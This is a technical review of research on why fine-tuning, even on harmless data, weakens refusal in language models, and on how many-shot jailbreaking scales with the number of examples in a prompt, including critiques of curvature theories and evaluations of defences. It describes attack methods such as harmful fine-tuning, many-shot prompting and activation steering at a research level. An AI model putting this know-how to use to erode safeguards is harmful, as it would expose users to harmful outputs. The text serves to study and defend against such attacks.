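Yang and colleagues also tried penalising only the part of the update along the alignment direction, and harmfulness stayed high. They read this as evidence that the direction of the constraint matters. But that part contains almost none of the update, so penalising it hardly restrains training. A fairer control would be a distance penalty that ignores the alignment direction. The closest method to this in their comparison, Lisa, limits how far the weights drift but also trains on safety examples. The better of its two versions averaged 10.8% unsafe replies across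 four tasks, against 6.9% for *AsFT*.

A variant for models whose base weights are unavailable provides a more direct test. It uses harmful data to estimate the harmful directions and steers fine-tuning away from them. Averaged across five training-set sizes, it cut unsafe replies from 14.8% to 9.0%, while the original method cut them to 3.2%. If the estimate had included all the dangerous directions, the variant should have worked about as well as the original, which penalises nearly every direction. The estimate evidently missed some directions that harmful fine-tuning could use.

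### An independent test of the alignment direction

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether the alignment difference separates harmful updates from useful ones. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they decomposed the difference between the aligned and base versions into components and took the largest as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics examples or 4,000 harmful examples, and measured how much of each update fell inside the subspace.

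The share of each update that lay in the alignment subspace grew in proportion to the size of the subspace, at the same rate for harmful and mathematical updates. Random subspaces of the same size contained just as large a share. Harmful updates therefore do not lie outside the alignment subspace any more than useful ones do.

Ponkshe and colleagues next kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. If moves within the subspace preserved safety, the harmful training should have lost its effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.80 before fine-tuning and 4.07 after the full harmful update. Keeping only the part in the largest three quarters of the alignment components gave 3.66, and a random subspace of the same size gave 3.56. The alignment projection also preserved more of the gain in mathematics than a random one did. They conclude that these directions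 strongly affect behaviour, whether the training is useful or harmful.

This tests a subspace that takes up much of each matrix, so it doesn't refute the finding that a model can move far along the single line d_aligned. But it is evidence against using the alignment difference to sort safe updates from unsafe ones.

Removing the alignment components worked no better. Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then deleted the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they deleted random parts, but mathematical ability fell faster. They also compared useful, harmful and safety-training updates, and found that the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that constraints based on the alignment difference control how much a model's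 behaviour changes, but not whether the change is harmful.

Orthogonality plays almost the opposite role in the theory of Springer and colleagues. They define the dangerous directions by how sensitive safety is to movement along them, and expect updates orthogonal to those directions to preserve safety. The two accounts can both hold, because the path that safety training took through weight space need not be the direction in which safety is easiest to damage. An update orthogonal to that path can therefore still move the weights in a dangerous direction.

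## Curvature theories of safety loss during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained eight chat models on five ordinary datasets. In 84 of 138 runs, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions weakened refusal the most. LoRA training on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, weakened refusal in all 21 runs across seven models, with a median rise of 22 points. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions usually changed the rate by only a few points, though mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B.

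Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can weaken a model's safety behaviours, which is puzzling if those behaviours depend on a few directions in weight space. Like a random perturbation, such training should barely move the weights along those directions. Springer and colleagues argue that this holds for the first steps of training, but that the path then bends towards those directions.

### A path that bends

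Springer and colleagues treat training as a continuous slide down the fine-tuning loss. If g is the gradient of that loss, the weights start at the aligned model θ* and move according to

dθ/dt = −g(θ)

In plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, the time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates.

The safety loss is ½δᵀFδ, where δ is the displacement from θ* and F is the Fisher matrix for safe replies. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a displacement in F's most sensitive directions, and let H be the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The theory applies when θ* meets three requirements, which together form the Alignment Instability Condition:

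- **Low-rank sensitivity.** F has a few large eigenvalues, none smaller than λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The first step almost misses the sensitive directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- **Curvature coupling.** The path bends into the sensitive directions: ‖F^(1/2) P H g‖ ≥ γ.

F^(1/2) is the square root of the matrix F. It converts a displacement into its effect on safety, because ½‖F^(1/2)δ‖² equals ½δᵀFδ.

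The product Hg is the acceleration of the weights. They move with velocity −g, and as they move, the gradient changes at the rate −Hg, so the velocity changes at the rate +Hg. Over a short time, the displacement is

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t²Hg + (terms of order t³)

The term −tg contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. The term ½t²Hg contributes at least ½γt² after weighting by F^(1/2), so the drift grows as the square of time. The safety loss is half the square of the drift:

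½ (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the safety loss by 2⁴, or 16. A model that had lost 0.01 after 50 updates would lose 0.16 after 100 and 2.56 after 200, if the law still held by then. Springer and colleagues argue that this is why safety failures look sudden.

A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let x matter only to the new task and y only to safety, and let the fine-tuning loss near the start be

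L = −x − cxy

At x = y = 0, the fine-tuning loss falls only along x, so training begins by increasing x alone. Once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the loss, so y starts to grow. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about ½ct². A safety loss of ½λy² is therefore about λc²t⁴/8.

### Problems with the derivation

Springer and colleagues state the law as proportional to λγ²t⁴, but the factor λ does not belong there because their γ already contains the Fisher weighting. In the two-weight model, γ is c√λ, so γ²t⁴/8 gives the correct answer, and another λ would count the sensitivity twice. The proof in their appendix ends with γ²t⁴. The extra λ, which does not change the exponent of t, would be right if γ measured the bend as a plain distance, as it does in the informal version of the theorem in their introduction.

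The law also doesn't cover the very start of training. The theorem on drift is

‖F^(1/2) P (θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ ½γt² − εt − (terms of order t³)

The right-hand side is negative until t exceeds a threshold of about 2ε/γ, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any drift before then. The appendix multiplies ε by the square root of F's largest eigenvalue, which moves the threshold but doesn't remove it. Just past the threshold, the guaranteed loss grows faster than t⁴. Doubling t from twice the threshold multiplies the guaranteed loss by 36, and doubling it from ten times the threshold multiplies the loss by about 18. But t must also be small enough for the t³ terms to be negligible, and the theorem doesn't ensure that any t above the threshold is that small.

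A more serious gap is the error in the quadratic form for safety loss. This error can grow as the cube of the distance moved, which is proportional to t, so the proof arrives at γ²t⁴/8 minus a term of order t³. When t is small, the t³ term can exceed the t⁴ term, making the result negative where the law should hold.

The law fails if safety in the two-weight model depends on y − ½cx² instead of y. This change does not affect the gradient, the Fisher matrix or γ at the starting point, so all three requirements still hold. But training moves the weights along x ≈ t and y ≈ ½ct², which leaves y − ½cx² almost unchanged. The safety loss then grows as t⁸, which is far slower at first. Such an exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a real model, but it shows that the loss depends both on how the path bends, which is all γ measures, and on how the model's outputs curve along the path.

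The derivation also assumes that the aligned model gives ideal safety replies exactly their ideal probabilities. If it doesn't, safety has a slope at the starting point, and early changes in safety are proportional to t, which is much larger than t⁴ when t is small. An appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker one that still rules out a slope. Another appendix lets the sensitive directions rotate during training. This subtracts a further multiple of t² from the guaranteed drift, so the quartic law holds only if the effect of the curvature coupling is larger than that of the rotation.

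Neither the experiments nor the appendices measure the exponent. The experiments test the low-rank structure of F and a score for finished fine-tunes, but they don't measure ε or γ. Springer and colleagues say that calculating the curvature takes too much compute to be practical. This is true of the full matrix H, but γ requires only the product Hg, which can be estimated from the gradients at two nearby points. In principle, one could therefore compute γ, a local measure, before training and compare it with the damage afterwards.

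### How refusal declines during training

Cao and colleagues tested some of their models partway through fine-tuning, which allows a rough comparison with the quartic law. The table shows medians for the 22 LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal. "Separation" is how far apart a probe trained on the original model places harmful and harmless requests just before the reply begins.

| Updates | Rise in harmful compliance | Separation, relative to the original |
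|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 points | 50% |
| 50 | 18 points | 46% |
| 100 | 20 points | 46% |
| 200 | 22 points | 45% |

From 25 to 50 updates, the rise in compliance doubled, whereas the law predicts sixteenfold growth. It then levelled off, partly because the learning rate was falling. These figures don't refute the law, which concerns the probabilities of replies rather than the compliance rate and may hold only for the first few updates. A proper test would record the negative log-likelihood of refusals after every early update. Judging by the separation figures, much happens in that period. The internal change was almost complete after 25 updates, when compliance had made less than half its eventual rise. Compliance would lag in this way if refusals had wide margins.

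In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless instructions and measured how far its weights drifted along a "danger direction", the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves the same model's weights. A reward model scored the safety of the model's replies. Early in training, the drift grew quickly from 0 to 6, while the safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0.

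This collapse was sudden even though the drift slowed down, because each further unit of drift did more damage. The quartic law describes a different kind of collapse, which looks sudden because the drift speeds up.

The damage also grew faster than a quadratic form would predict. As the number of training examples from another instruction dataset increased from 3,000 to 50,000 across runs, the final drift rose from about 8 to 12 and the final safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3. Measured from a starting score of about 5, the loss of safety grew 4.4-fold, whereas a loss proportional to the square of the drift would have grown 2.25-fold. The comparison is loose, because the danger direction is not one of F's eigenvectors and a reward score is not a log-probability. The pattern also varied by dataset, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declining in two phases on one and more evenly on the other.

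*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests the quadratic form on forgetting rather than loss of safety. It compares the form's predictions with the actual loss on pretraining text after models were fine-tuned on code. The predictions were close at small learning rates, but they usually overestimated the damage and became less accurate as the learning rate rose. A tester therefore can't assume that the quadratic estimate is too low, or correct it with one fixed factor.

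### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues test their theory with an Overlap Score, which estimates how far a fine-tune has moved a model in directions that matter to safety. For each weight matrix, they compress the change ΔW into a list v of 4,096 numbers using a random projection, and calculate

OS = vᵀFv

Here F is the Fisher matrix, estimated from 100 safe replies and compressed in the same way. Apart from a factor of ½, this is the quadratic estimate of safety loss.

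They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. A model judge then rated the replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random general instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
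| Mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Selected general instructions | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

When training changed all the weights, the two sets of bad advice and the harmful examples produced much higher Overlap Scores than the summaries, random instructions and mathematics. The exception was the selected instructions, which earlier researchers had chosen because their gradients resemble those of harmful examples. These instructions raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models, but their Overlap Scores did not clearly differ from those of the benign sets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the variety of the instructions or noise from the random projection may explain this.

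The score missed only one case in seven, but that miss is important. Bad medical advice is not benign data, so the selected instructions are the closest thing in the experiment to ordinary data that does severe damage. Mathematics also fits poorly, since it belongs to the low-overlap group but raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42.

Under LoRA, the Overlap Score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make the original model's Fisher matrix a poor guide. They also say that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's score stayed essentially the same after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics. This result is compatible with the theory because γ may have been small in those runs, but until someone measures γ, any other result would be compatible too.

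Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, from the training data and a Fisher matrix, but its formula requires ΔW, the weight change from a finished fine-tune. By then, one can also measure the model's refusals directly by giving it a few hundred harmful requests. The score could still help to screen many fine-tunes without generating harmful text, or to find the layers where most of the overlap lies. Forecasting the risk before training would require an estimate of ΔW, perhaps from a short trial run. It would also be useful to test whether the score predicts safety loss better than the length of ΔW alone, because doubling an update's length quadruples its score even if the direction stays the same.

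Wang and colleagues come closer to forecasting safety loss. They scored each training example by the single update it would cause, comparing how far that update points in the danger direction with how far it points in the direction of safety training. They ranked the examples in a harmless dataset by this score and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of five groups of 1,000. From the riskiest group to the safest, the attack success rates were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. The rate fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 such tests across three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction.

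This method needs earlier fine-tuning runs to find the two directions, so it does not rely on the intact model alone. It also worked best at points in weight space where safety was already sensitive to further drift. When Wang and colleagues calculated the scores at an insensitive point, the group ranked riskiest had an attack success rate of only 38%. That supports the claim that gradients at the start can miss later danger. But the good results show that the slope at a well-chosen point contains much of the information, without any calculation of curvature.

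Variation between runs also limits any forecast made before training. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, runs with the same model and data but different random seeds ended with harmful compliance rates that differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A single value of γ for a model and a dataset can't account for these differences.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

The quartic law requires sensitive directions that an unrelated task initially avoids. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions in which safety training moves the weights affect both useful and harmful behaviour. When they trained base models on safe replies alone, to separate safety from the rest of alignment training, the resulting update overlapped more with the update from training on mathematics than with the one from training on harmful data. They found no distinct safety subspace in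 individual layers either.

These experiments don't directly test the theory, because its sensitive directions may not be the ones in which safety training moved the weights. But the objection still matters for the exponent. If the sensitive directions serve many tasks, an ordinary task should move the weights along them from the first step. The drift is then proportional to the training time t and the safety loss to t², so doubling t multiplies the loss by 4, even if the path is straight. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this as a separate, first-order regime. Measuring ‖Pg‖ at the start would show which regime a given fine-tune is in. Comparing the Fisher matrices for safe and ordinary replies would show whether the sensitive directions are specific to safety.

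Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace in the activations. For each set of prompts, they found the directions along which the activations varied most. The directions for two harmful sets were not consistently more similar to each other than to those for mathematics prompts. This can be true even though the probes of Cao and colleagues were nearly perfect. Two groups of points can spread out in the same directions and still have a gap between them, like houses on two parallel streets, and that gap is enough for a probe to distinguish them.

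### Curvature and finite steps

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, measures curvature effects during training, though not for refusal. The experiments fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, on narrow data mixed with varying amounts of pretraining text. Training then continued on pretraining text alone, which gradually erased the narrow behaviour. For each update δ, the change in the narrow task's loss L is approximately

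∇L · δ + ½ δᵀH_L δ

where H_L is the Hessian of L. The slope term is positive when the update works directly against the narrow task. The curvature term can be positive even when it doesn't.

The curvature term became more important as the share of narrow data increased. The loss also became sharper along the direction in which training moved back towards pretraining. Curvature can therefore erase a behaviour even when gradients do not conflict, so safety training that uses a narrow set of refusals may be vulnerable.

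The study describes this as support for recent theories of forgetting caused by curvature, but the mechanism differs from that of Springer and colleagues. H_L is the curvature of the behaviour being lost, and it determines how much a given step damages that behaviour. In the quartic law, the curvature of the new task's loss also bends the path. The curvature term also depends on step size. If training takes twice as many steps, each half as long, the slope terms add up to about the same total, but the total of the curvature terms halves. The curvature terms would vanish under the continuous training that the quartic law assumes. The effect measured in Pythia therefore comes from taking steps of finite size.

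### Safety routing

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a model still represents harmful requests as harmful after fine-tuning, but that the "routing" that turns this representation into a refusal is disrupted. They locate this failure near the model's output.

The experiments used released versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, along with copies given further safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. Each model was then fine-tuned on 100 harmless instructions, with all weights updated. The table shows attack success rates before and after this fine-tuning.

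| Safety training | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model only | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| 256 more examples | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 72.4% |
| 10,000 more examples | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 67.5% |

The additional safety training gave a perfect score before fine-tuning, but in three of four cases the model ended up less safe than the released version after the same fine-tuning. Part of Llama's failure was not specific to safety, since the released model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen's fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, so its results are better evidence of a selective loss of refusal. LoRA training on the same number of examples left the released Llama's attack success rate at 2.4%, but 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%.

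Guo and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix in each part of the network. Further safety training reduced it about a hundredfold in most layers. Saturation could produce much of this reduction, because the eigenvalues of their version of the matrix are proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the model look a hundred times flatter but increases the refusal margin only slightly. This helps explain how a much flatter model could still lose its refusals after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

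After benign fine-tuning, the eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold in one component of the last layer but continued to fall in the middle layers. For a science question task, the rise was only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the routing near the output fragile. But a model that has become less certain to refuse will have larger refusal gradients, so the rise may be a result of lost refusals instead of their cause. Its concentration in the last layers is more informative, because lower confidence alone would tend to raise the values throughout the network. Under either explanation, the measurement can't forecast the loss of safety because it is made afterward.

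To test for a causal role, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of the safe model, at the point where the reply begins. Replacing them at the last layer restored 96.9% of the original refusal margin. This is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the last layer's activations almost completely determine the next token, so a patch there would work wherever the damage was. Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened refusal began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network.

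Guo and colleagues also tested whether safety loss requires training examples that directly oppose safety. They selected the 100 instructions whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training. Fine-tuning the released Llama on these gave an attack success rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random instructions. The initial gradient direction therefore matters, but choosing the least dangerous examples was far from enough to preserve safety. This fits a training path that starts out harmless and then bends, but it also fits the simpler explanation that even the least dangerous examples in the set overlap somewhat with the sensitive directions from the start.

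The best evidence for routing is how easily refusal returns. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the reply with a fixed apology, without changing any weights, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama copy with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the copy with 256 examples. The apology can't teach a model which requests are harmful, though it can make a refusal the most natural continuation for any request. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the loss landscape. They found that the landscape's shape for harmful content survives fine-tuning, and infer that safety behaviours move to less influential parts of weight space instead of disappearing.

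## How refusal changes as the number of examples in a prompt grows

Most fine-tuning studies test a model before and after an attack but provide little information about how it changes in between. With many-shot prompting, a tester can easily track this change by adding example dialogues to the prompt one at a time and testing the model after each.

### A power law in the number of examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to study this attack with hundreds of examples. Earlier versions used only a few because models could not process much text at once. The table shows how often Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, complied with four kinds of harmful request.

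| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The smallest nonzero rate is one reply in 256, so the four-example test found at most one failure in each category. The rates were still rising at 205 examples.

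Anil and colleagues found a more regular pattern in the negative log-likelihood of harmful replies. They chose particular harmful replies in advance and measured the probability that the model gave to each. With n examples in the prompt, the average negative log-likelihood was

NLL(n) = C n^(−α) + B

C sets the level of the curve, α sets how quickly it falls, and B is its floor. If B is zero, the curve is a straight line on a log-log plot, and α is its steepness. The same formula fitted ordinary tasks such as trivia questions. Anil and colleagues therefore suspect that the attack uses the same mechanism that lets models learn from any examples in a prompt. If so, the attack would be hard to block without damaging that useful ability.

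### A toy response curve

As an invented case, take a question with one fixed harmful answer, and suppose that the answer's negative log-likelihood is 10/√n.

| Examples | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

A tester who asks 100 such questions, each after four examples, has about an even chance of seeing no harmful answers. Counting failures hides the trend for the same reason that thresholded outputs hide a shrinking refusal margin. But the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer has already halved between one example and four. If it keeps halving with every fourfold increase in examples, the harmful answer becomes more likely than not by 256 examples.

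This forecast works only on logarithmic axes. On ordinary axes, the curve at four examples is falling by 0.625 per example. A straight line with that slope reaches zero at 12 examples, which would mean certain compliance, but the true probability of compliance there is about 6%. A tester can therefore use prompts with few examples to forecast a failure at a much larger number, but only if the tester knows the shape of the curve.

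Real harmful replies are usually much longer than one fixed answer. For the requests in the first table, the negative log-likelihood of the chosen replies was still around 400 or more with 64 examples. A reply with a negative log-likelihood of 400 has a probability of e^(−400), so the model would effectively never produce it word for word. Even so, Claude 2.0 complied with 14% to 37% of these requests at 64 examples, because many other replies also comply. For long replies, the power law describes how quickly harmful text becomes more likely, but a tester needs separate data to convert that into an attack success rate. The conversion is direct only for short answers, such as those to the yes-or-no questions about psychopathic attitudes that Anil and colleagues put to five models. All five gave the harmful answer almost every time after about 128 examples.

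### What safety training does to the level and the slope

Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during ordinary safety training, both supervised and by reinforcement learning. Its level, C, rose, so a harmful reply became less likely at any given number of examples, but its slope, α, did not fall. They then trained models specifically to respond safely to attack prompts with up to ten examples. In tests with up to 30 examples, C had risen again and α was almost unchanged.

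Raising the level does buy some protection. If B is zero, the number of examples needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a value L is

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

With α = ½, doubling C quadruples the number of examples needed. In the toy case, the harmful answer would reach 54% at 1,024 examples instead of 256. That may be enough to protect a model that can't read that many examples, but Anil and colleagues note that the longest prompts models could read grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer examples.

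A later study, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), did change the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, including attack prompts with 8 to 65 examples that ended in a safe reply. They also tested input sanitization, which strips user-submitted text of the special markers that separate speakers.

With 48 examples in the prompt, fine-tuning raised the share of replies that model judges rated appropriate from about 55% to 98% on one set of harmful questions, and from about 4% to 98% on a set designed to make the model insult its user. After fine-tuning, extra examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely in three of the four test sets. In the fourth, the harmful reply still became more likely, with its negative log-likelihood falling by about 2.5% each time the number of examples doubled. Input sanitization alone stopped nearly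 all the attacks on the three sets of harmful questions, but it worked less well against the insults.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to training on attack prompts both with and without the standard markers. Their training prompts were also much longer than the ten-example prompts that Anil and colleagues used. The fine-tuned model learned a harmless pattern from examples as well as before, so a developer can apparently flatten the curve for harmful examples without losing the model's ability to learn from harmless ones. Its style became somewhat worse, as judges preferred the original model's replies in long ordinary conversations.

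### Examples as evidence

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a curve from the idea that a model infers which task it is doing. Each example is evidence for some tasks and against others, and the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. With a harmful task (subscript 1) and a safe one (subscript 0), the probability of another harmful reply after n examples is

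p(n) = [ρ₁ P₁^(kn+1) + ρ₀ P₀^(kn+1)] / [ρ₁ P₁^(kn) + ρ₀ P₀^(kn)]

The priors ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the probabilities the model assigns to each task before it sees any examples. P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of a harmful reply under each task, and k is how efficiently the model learns from an example. Safety training could lower ρ₁, the prior for the harmful task, or it could lower P₁ by damaging the model's ability to do that task, and a power law doesn't distinguish between these effects.

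Lowering the prior delays the failure by a fixed number of examples. Suppose the odds of the harmful task start at 1 to 1,000 and each example multiplies them by 1.2. The odds are even after about 38 examples. If safety training lowers the starting odds a hundredfold, to 1 to 100,000, they are even after about 63 examples, a delay of 25.

Arora and colleagues tested suppression on small transformers that they trained from scratch on sequences from five artificial sources. They fine-tuned the models on one source to suppress the other four, then tried to bring the suppressed sources back with examples in the prompt. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the models' priors sharply but left most of their knowledge intact, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. Direct preference optimization reduced the models' knowledge of the suppressed sources, but it also made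 them worse at modelling the source it was supposed to favour.

Arora and colleagues also compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The safety-trained version had lower priors for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples it still performed the harmful task. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that training raised the level of the curve without changing its slope. However, separating priors from knowledge depends on the Bayesian formula being right, and other formulas fitted the same curves about as well. Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian.

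*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models later examples as counting for less than earlier ones, with the logarithm of the odds growing as the number of examples raised to a power below 1. Safety training that lowers the starting odds therefore increases the number of examples needed by a larger factor than it would if every example counted equally. If the evidence grows as the square root of the number of examples, lowering the starting odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies the number needed to reach even odds by 2.8, compared with 1.7 if the evidence grows at a constant rate.

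The experiments used yes-or-no questions about five personas, three of them harmful, with up to 128 examples. Steering the models by adding a fixed direction to their activations shifted the whole curve sideways, as if it had changed the prior. Near the point of even odds, a slight change in either the steering or the number of examples could therefore switch the model's behaviour. Steering too weak to switch the behaviour by itself can still reduce the number of examples an attacker needs.

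Harmless examples should count as evidence in the other direction. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, write the log-odds of a harmful mode after k examples, of which a share r are harmful, as

log-odds = starting log-odds + k (rα − (1 − r)β)

where α and β are the average strengths of a harmful and a harmless example. Harmful evidence builds up only if rα exceeds (1 − r)β. The formula also implies that a long enough run of harmful examples always wins, but only because Zhang and colleagues assume that safety training never reduces the prior to zero and that every example keeps adding the same average amount.

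Two clusters described the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B under different prompts better than one, three or four did, which supports the claim that two modes are enough. But if most of the prompts contained mainly harmful or mainly harmless examples, the clusters might just reflect the two kinds of prompt.

Anil and colleagues put 20 refusals in front of an attack with 205 examples, and the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. This roughly fits the idea of cancelling evidence, because if each refusal cancels one harmful example, 185 remain and the drop should be small. A short written warning before and after the prompt worked far better, cutting the success rate to 2%.

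### Long prompts as temporary fine-tuning

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a long prompt of harmful examples acts like fine-tuning that lasts for a single reply. On this account, reading the examples shifts the model's activations in the direction that training on them would.

Activations were recorded from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the end of a fixed harmful request, after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples, and projected onto two dimensions that mostly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. With one example, the request's activations lay among those of harmful requests. They moved steadily towards those of harmless requests as the number of examples grew, and were among them by 16.

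This shows that the effect accumulates, but not that it resembles fine-tuning, because growing evidence for a harmful task could produce the same drift. A direct test would be to fine-tune the model on the same examples and check whether its activations move in the same direction, but Chen and colleagues don't do this.

The mathematical argument is also inconclusive. It assumes that the prompt changes the activations as a gradient step on the examples would, which is much of what it is meant to prove. It also relies on a first-order approximation that holds only for small shifts. In the formula, the shift is a step size multiplied by the average effect of the N examples. An average doesn't grow just because N does, so the formula predicts the observed drift only if the step size grows with N.

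The account did lead to an effective defence. Chen and colleagues added a single example of a refusal to the prompt and measured the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was 63.5% without it. The result depended heavily on where they put the refusal:

| Position of the refusal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% |
| Middle of the attack examples | 42.5% |
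| End, after the harmful request | 4.2% |

The defence barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 9.0% to 9.2%, so the refusal at the end didn't make the model refuse everything.

A plain sum of evidence can't explain this table, because adding the same items in a different order gives the same total. The drift account fits the table a little better, since the last step of training often has an outsized effect. But the simplest explanation may be that models give more weight to the end of the prompt. Either way, the number of harmful examples is an incomplete measure of how much a prompt weakens refusal.

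### Forecasting long prompts from short ones

Arora and colleagues tested extrapolation on their small models by fitting several formulas to the first 5% of each curve and measuring how well each formula predicted the rest. The errors below are relative to the average probability. The bounded power law is a version of the power law that starts out flat.

| Formula | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when forecasting from the first 5% |
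|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Bayesian, with more free parameters | 0.027 | 0.182 |

All five formulas fit the complete curves almost equally well, but the largest forecast error is nearly four times the smallest. A good fit to existing data is therefore poor evidence that a formula will extrapolate. The published comparison for seven real models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, covers only fits to the whole curve, and the formulas again fit about equally well. Bigelow and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual probabilities, but they tested the predictions on held-out steering strengths, not on longer prompts.

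Two features of real curves can mislead a forecast from short prompts. One is a flat start. Anil and colleagues found that their models settled into a straight line only after enough examples, and that the bounded power law

NLL(n) = C (1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + B

described short prompts better. Suppose that C = 10, n₀ = 16, α = ½ and B = 0. A straight line on logarithmic axes through the values at one and four examples predicts a 0.09% chance of the harmful answer at 256 examples. The true figure is 8.8%, about a hundred times higher.

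A floor causes the opposite error. If the curve is 8/√n + 2, the same kind of line predicts 27% at 256 examples, but the true figure is 8.2%. The true figure stays below 13.5% however long the prompt is.

A forecast is fairly reliable when the negative log-likelihood has followed the same line over several doublings of the number of examples and the target is only one or two doublings further. But a forecast for 256 examples based on results from one to four depends almost entirely on the choice of formula.

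Small errors in the slope matter too. Ackerman and Panickssery could test only up to 48 examples on their harmful questions because of an 8,192-token limit. For the test set that still had a slope, they projected that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at about 256 examples. But within their margin of error, the negative log-likelihood could fall by 2% to 3% each time the number of examples doubles, and that range alone puts the failure anywhere between about 200 and 2,200 examples.

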